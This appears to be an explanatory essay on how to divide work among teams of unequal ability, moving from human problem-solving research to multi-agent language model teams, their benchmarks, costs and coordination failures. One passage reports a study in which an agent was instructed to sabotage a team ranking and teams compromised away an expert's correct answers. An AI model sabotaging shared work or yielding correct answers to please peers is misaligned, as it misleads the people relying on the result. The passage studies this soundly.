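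But self-selection doesn't direct people to the problems that need them most. Most people may avoid a hard question, leaving it with very few or no answers, while an easy one gets more than it needs. Self-selection also fails on misleading questions, which people volunteer to answer because they are confident in a wrong answer. A workshop that let technicians choose their repairs would still need a way to get the neglected ones done, such as the stimulus in Halmes's simulation, which rises when a problem is abandoned.

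### Diversity and ability

Even if a team could identify its ablest members, it might not want to put them all on the same problem. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a team of agents picked at random from a varied population could beat a team of the best individual performers. When the population is large, the best performers tend to approach problems in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

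Suppose there are four possible plans for a repair, worth 20, 60, 70 and 100. Ana can turn either of the first two into the plan worth 70, but can't improve on that. Ben can turn the plan worth 70 into the one worth 100, but can't improve the first two. If all four plans are equally likely starting points, Ana working alone ends with 77.5 on average and Ben with 70. Ana and a colleague who thinks the same way still average 77.5, while Ana and Ben working together always reach 100.

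Hong and Page's simulation has many more solutions, arranged in a circle and given random values. As Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) explain in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, each agent has a set of step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 11, and checks the solutions that many places ahead of the team's best so far. The next agent starts from the best solution the previous one reached. Smaldino and colleagues note that such models assume everyone agrees on which solution is better and willingly shares it. The first assumption did not hold for the teams that argued over advertisements.

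Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random team almost certainly outperforms a team of the same size made up of the top performers from a large enough population. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that some agent can improve on any solution except the best, and that there is a single best type of agent. The team of top performers then consists entirely of copies of that type. The random team almost certainly contains every type, so it can always make progress until it reaches the best solution.

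In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified an error in the original theorem that an extra assumption repairs. Her main objection was that the theorem proves very little because its conclusion is almost built into its assumptions. The random team includes the best type of agent along with all the others, so the theorem doesn't show that diversity can replace ability. In the example, Ben is useful only because Ana is there too. Thompson also argued that random selection, not diversity, explained the simulation's result, and that neither the theorem nor the simulation supports claims about social diversity in real organisations.

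The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection helps in the simulation because it produces teams with varied methods. This answers the point about randomness but not the objection to the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues then changed the simulation so that neighbouring solutions had more similar values. On some of these smoother problems, the best performers beat the random team. When values are completely random, step sizes that work well on one problem are no guide to the next, so the "best" agents have no expertise that carries over. Technicians learn things on one repair that help with the next, so the smoother version is a better comparison for a workshop.

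Results from human teams favour ability over diversity. Almaatouq and colleagues (2023) found that the average skill of a team's members had more than twice as large an effect on its score as differences in skill between them. It had three times the effect of members' social perceptiveness, measured by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes. The study also examined differences in method, which are closer to what Hong and Page meant by diversity. Some participants first gave students their favourite rooms and then fixed the conflicts, while others began with the conflicts. Mixing the two approaches had no detectable effect, though two ways of doing one puzzle are a narrow test of diversity. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) reports that reviews of other studies found correlations of 0.29 and 0.40 between members' average ability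 and team results.

### From one problem to several

Hong and Page's argument is about who should join a team that has one problem. It doesn't determine how to divide several problems among the members, because moving Ben to Ana's repair leaves Ben's own repair undone. The room experiment's results on skill don't determine this either. Almaatouq and colleagues rescaled scores separately at each level of complexity, so their results show that skilled teams do better, but not whether their lead in raw score is largest on complex tasks.

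Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Problem Solving*, offer a model that can connect the two questions. A problem involves several topics, and a person solves it only by knowing enough about every one. A team solves it if, for each topic, at least one member knows enough. Suppose there are three topics. On an easy problem, a weaker person has an 80% chance of knowing enough about each topic and an abler one 90%. On a hard problem, the chances are 10% and 20%. If each team has three equally able members, the chances of solving the whole problem are:

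| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker person alone | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| Abler person alone | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Weaker team | 97.6% | 2.0% |
| Abler team | 99.7% | 11.6% |

When two individuals divide an easy and a hard problem, they solve more on average if the abler one takes the easy problem (0.73 solutions instead of 0.52). Two teams do better if the abler team takes the hard problem (1.09 instead of 1.02). Both teams almost always solve the easy problem, so the abler team has little advantage there, while pooling knowledge gives it a realistic chance of solving the hard one. The model assumes perfect communication. If a team often fails to recognise which member is right about a topic, its chances move back towards those of its members working alone, and giving the abler team the easy problem may again be better.

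## Teams of AI agents

A technician like Ana can do only one repair at a time, but a developer can run many copies of the strongest language model at once. The main reason to include weaker models in a team is that they cost less, although some are also better at particular parts of a job. The developer has to decide which parts are worth the strongest model's price, and whether several agents do better than one agent with the same computing budget.

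In this section, an agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web, reads the result and chooses its next action. Its cost depends mainly on how many tokens (words and pieces of words) it reads and writes. A router or cascade is meant to find one model to answer each problem, whereas in a team several agents work on the same problem.

There are three common designs:

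| Design | How it works | Where ability matters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Each agent works alone, and a program combines their answers, usually by a vote | How much weight each agent's answer gets |
| Lead agent | One agent divides the job, gives the parts to workers and combines their results | Which model leads and which models do the parts |
| Peers in discussion | Agents read one another's answers over several rounds, then agree or vote | Whether weaker agents defer to stronger ones |

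In many teams, the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts (the written instructions they receive), so they are specialised but equally able. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *X-MAS* that most existing systems, including some with separate coders and testers, use one model for every role.

### When a team beats a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with these three designs and with a hybrid, in which workers under a lead agent can also message each other. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with three agents or three workers in a standard team. In the main experiment, every agent in a team ran on the same model. A program joined the independent agents' answers together, so that design did not test voting.

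The average success rates on five of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

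The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is a set of command-line tasks. Single agents succeeded 34% of the time, independent agents 35% and teams with a lead agent 28%.

The work in Finance-Agent is easy to divide. One worker can read a company's official filings while another looks for news and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. When a lead agent divided the task among three workers, it assigned one to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. Any agent could see both at once, so only the third worker did anything necessary.

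Agents can also lose information when they hand work over. If each handover has a 5% chance of dropping something the next agent needs, a job with ten handovers avoids any such loss only about 60% of the time.

Single agents had similar success rates on Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, which suggests the three were about equally hard. But adding a lead agent and workers raised scores by 28 points on Finance-Agent, made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered scores by 7 points on Terminal-Bench. A job's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether a team will help.

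Kim and colleagues put more emphasis on a threshold, concluding that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But on Workbench, agents that discussed the work as peers did better than a single agent, which already succeeded 63% of the time. The regression term for the threshold is also not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark (P = 0.105). With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of tasks that are hard to divide.

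Kim and colleagues tried to give single agents and teams equal computing budgets, but the teams may have had larger ones. They report that every system used about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average, but also that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a team with a lead agent, with almost the same success rate. That would mean the team used about three times as many tokens. A single agent was also limited to ten steps, while three workers under a lead agent could take up to 45 between them. If the teams had larger budgets, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, but part of their gain on Finance-Agent may come from the extra computation.

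Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of teams, because they compare a single agent with the best of four team designs. In the original experiment, a formula correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out test cases. For the newer models, it always predicted the hybrid design, which was never the best.

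### Work that splits into independent parts

Supporters of agent teams reply that teams are for jobs with many independent parts, and that the losses come from using them for other work. The best-known example is the research feature in Anthropic's chatbot Claude, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five workers that search at the same time, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research tests.

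One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search among its workers and found the answer, but the single agent, which searched step by step, did not.

Willison, a programmer, had long been sceptical of agent teams. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on the account, attributes their benefit mainly to memory. The models could process at most 200,000 tokens at once, so a single agent could run out of room on a long search, while each worker in a team started with its own 200,000 tokens. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

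The single agent had a smaller token budget than the team. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. According to an article on DEV Community, Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from searching more.

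A fairer test would let the single agent try four times and keep its best-supported answer. It might still fail on the question about board members, because each attempt would run into the same memory limit. If so, the team's advantage is that it can benefit from more computation.

Even on suitable work, a team needs careful instructions. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 workers for simple questions, and workers distracted each other with constant updates. In the later system, the lead agent gives each worker a goal, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

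### Which agents need to understand each other

Some jobs have parts that can be done separately, such as researching the boards of two companies, but in many jobs the parts affect one another. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) simulates jobs of this second kind. It defines a specialist as an agent that can interpret the actions of few other agents, and a generalist as one that can interpret the actions of many. This differs from concentrating on one kind of problem, since an agent that only checks code could still understand what all the others are doing.

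Each simulated group had to set 32 variables to maximise its score on a mathematical task. The groups had 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents and divided the variables equally, so each agent in a group of eight controlled four. At each step, an agent chose its values using a version of the task that included only its own variables and those of the agents it could interpret. For example, if the task was to maximise the average of all 32 variables, an agent that controlled four variables and could interpret one other agent maximised the average of their eight variables.

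Meluso and colleagues ran about 1.7 million trials, with 18 patterns of connections between agents and 30 tasks. They rated each task on four sources of difficulty: generating good new solutions, choosing among alternatives, coordinating decisions that depend on each other, and negotiating between conflicting goals. Across all tasks, having more connections raised performance by only 0.07 standard deviations. The estimates for tasks that were high in each kind of difficulty were much larger:

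| Source of difficulty | More connections | More evenly spread connections |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | +0.87 | +0.77 |
| Choosing | +0.97 | +1.10 |
| Coordinating | +1.60 | +1.84 |
| Negotiating | −0.55 | −0.68 |

Groups of generalists did better at generating, choosing and coordinating, while groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better at negotiating. Meluso and colleagues suggest that when agents with conflicting goals all follow one another closely, they may settle on a poor compromise before looking for something that suits everyone.

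The directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes, because each figure in the table adds the effect of the kind of task to the effect of the connections. Connecting agents would not by itself raise performance on a coordination task by 1.60 standard deviations. Groups in which every agent could interpret every other were an exception, doing worse at coordinating and better at negotiating than the general pattern would suggest.

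The simulation also limited how much of each variable's range an agent could search in one step. This stands in for limits on reasoning. For groups of eight, the average scores, where 1 is the best possible, and the number of steps taken were:

| Search limit per step | No connections | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
| ±1% | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
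| ±0.1% | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

When agents can make only tiny changes, knowing about the others helps them see which direction leads to improvement. When they can make larger changes, they have many more combinations to consider, and each extra connection adds more variables without adding computing power. Specialists then do better because each has a smaller problem to solve. With the middle limit on the size of changes, specialists reach better solutions but take longer.

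The "specialists" in this table could not interpret the other agents, so they were closer to independent workers than to a team. The pattern was similar with two other search methods, but it reversed at the ±10% limit for agents that tried changes at random. All the agents in a group were equally good at searching, and none were language models. The results are therefore about who needs information from whom, and they don't show which agent should take the hardest part.

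### How errors spread and what coordination costs

A lead agent can catch its workers' mistakes before they reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' records, so 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share for single agents.

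Teams with a lead agent overlooked something already established at a rate of 8%, compared with between 16% and 25% for a single agent. But more communication also created new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a lead agent, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examined seven existing systems on more than 200 tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which summarises the study, the systems often did little better than a single agent. People read the agents' records and identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from the team's setup, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information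 that never reached the agent that needed it. The rest came from poor checking or stopping too soon.

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they do not show how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have failed on the same tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which clearer roles and better management of the agents were not enough to solve the problems. This is unsurprising if every role runs on the same model, because a clearer role can't give one agent an ability that the others lack.

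Coordination also takes up much of a team's effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent needed about 7 rounds of reasoning per task, a team of peers needed 26, a team with a lead agent 28 and the hybrid team 44. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *Where do all the tokens go in agentic software engineering?* reports that 54% of the tokens in such systems are input, partly because agents keep passing each other the full history of the job.

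The best size for a team is uncertain. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. This doesn't make eight the best size, because total token use kept rising and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the work. Kim and colleagues argue that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason well, although one of their models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. The trade-off is different if the budget can grow with the team.

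### How a team averages away its expert

A team can also lose a correct answer during discussion, even when one of its members has it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) records an example from a classic exercise in research on human teams. The members imagine they have crashed on the Moon and rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. The team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in its ranking and in NASA's. One of four agents received NASA's reasoning about every item, and the other three learned from their prompts that this agent was the expert.

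One non-expert argued for moving a portable heating unit up to seventh place because of the extreme temperatures on the Moon. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Nobody refuted this, and another non-expert agreed that the expert's points were valid, but still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

After four rounds of discussion, the team takes a majority vote, in which three non-experts can outvote the expert. Suppose the heating unit belongs in 13th place and the team puts it eighth. The unit is then five places too high, and five other items each move down by one, so this compromise adds 10 to the team's error.

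Across many such discussions, the team's error on the Moon exercise was 79% higher than the expert's when the team was not told who the expert was, and 82% higher when it was told. In a similar exercise about a shipwreck, the figures were 56% and 59%. Knowing who the expert was seemed to help in a third exercise, choosing a student president, but the team's error was still 74% higher than the expert's. The main problem in these exercises was that teams did not make use of the expert, even when they knew who it was.

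In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more did significantly worse than their expert, and teams whose non-experts deferred did better. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. If a team averages its members' views, an expert has half the influence in a pair but only an eighth in a team of eight. The same averaging meant that one agent instructed to ruin the ranking had little effect. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because their developers train them to be agreeable, but did not test this. The exercises used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so stronger models may behave differently.

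Pappu and colleagues contrast these teams with human teams, which they say perform as well as a known expert. But the human pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues studied also underused their more accurate member, so the difference may be smaller than the paper suggests.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models with real differences in ability, using 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

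| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

In the paper's headline result, teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. The "best member" is whichever model answered each question correctly, if any did, so this is the same unattainable standard as the oracle in the studies of routers. The teams trailed the single model that did best overall by only half a point to two points on four benchmarks, which could be chance, and by 10.5 points on MATH-500. They did no better than that model even though they used much more computing power, since four models answered over several rounds.

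Teams that knew which member was best for each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This advantage was artificial, because the experimenters had identified that member from the results. Even with it, the teams scored 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, when copying that member's answer every time would have scored 47.5%.

Teams still did better with discussion than with a simple majority vote. Votes taken without discussion were right on 14% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 28% for the team, and were 2 to 7 points behind on the other benchmarks. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), many errors appeared just after agents first saw one another's answers, and teams sometimes suppressed a correct minority. The study examined 3,211 failed attempts and no successful ones, so we can't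 tell from it how often seeing other answers corrects a mistake.

### A strong leader or strong workers

Anthropic gave the lead to its stronger model, which assumes that planning and combining the results are the parts where extra ability matters most. It did not report how the team performed with the models the other way round. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on 100 web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus:

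| Strong and weak model | Strong lead, weak workers | Weak lead, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

All three pairs did better when the strong model did the searching, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives two different scores for the team using only Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% and 32%, so it is unclear whether the mixed Claude team did slightly worse than that team or clearly better.

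Even if strong workers give better results, a strong lead can be better value, because workers usually use far more tokens. Suppose that a job succeeds only if both the plan and the searches are good. The strong model plans well 90% of the time and searches well 80% of the time, and the weak model does so 80% and 50% of the time. The strong model costs five times as much per token, and searching uses nine times as many tokens as planning. With these invented numbers, the results are:

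| Lead | Workers | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 40% | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 45% | 14 |
| Weak | Strong | 64% | 46 |
| Strong | Strong | 72% | 50 |

Strong workers raise the weak team's success rate by 24 points for 36 more units of cost, while a strong lead raises it by 5 points for 4 more units. The strong lead therefore gives more improvement per unit of cost, so Anthropic's choice could make sense even if the strong model's advantage is largest in searching.

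Mixed teams of peers did better in the same experiments. One copy of GPT-5 in discussion with two of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, compared with 50% for three copies of GPT-5. On average, the mixed teams scored 2 points more than teams of only the stronger model. A gain that small could easily be chance, but the weaker members did not appear to hold the stronger ones back.

A team can also choose roles as it works. Kim and colleagues mention work by Dang and colleagues (2025) on a "puppeteer" that directs the other agents. The puppeteer's improvements came from compact structures in which agents pass work around in loops.

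Ye and colleagues compared models more systematically, testing 27 of them in five subjects on five roles: answering questions, revising answers, combining several answers, planning, and judging whether an answer was right. No model was best at everything. Among the ordinary chat models, for example, Llama 3.1 70B was the best at combining answers to mathematics problems but was not among the top three at solving them.

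They then took four team designs and gave each role to a model that had done well in it. The assignment problem is easy here because one model can fill several roles, so each role can go to the model that does it best. On average across the five subjects, the mixed teams scored 2 to 6 points higher than the same designs running entirely on their best single model.

The gains were larger when Ye and colleagues combined a chat model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, one team design scored 23% with only the chat model, 0% with only the reasoning model and 70% with both. The reasoning model must be better at mathematics than the 0% suggests, since it scored 40% on the same questions in another design. It probably failed at another part of its role, such as giving its output in the required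 form. An agent's ability to solve a problem alone can be a poor guide to its value in a team. For example, a small model trained for mathematics scored 79% on mathematics problems in a team that debated its answers, but only 2% in a design with more varied roles.

Ye and colleagues compared mixed teams with single-model teams of the same design. Their main results do not include a model working alone with an equal budget, so the results support mixing models in an existing team, but not using a team in the first place. Mixing worked reliably only after someone had measured how well the models performed in each role. When they tried five plausible mixes without these measurements, three did slightly better than the best single-model team, one did slightly worse, and one got only 24.8% of the mathematics problems right.
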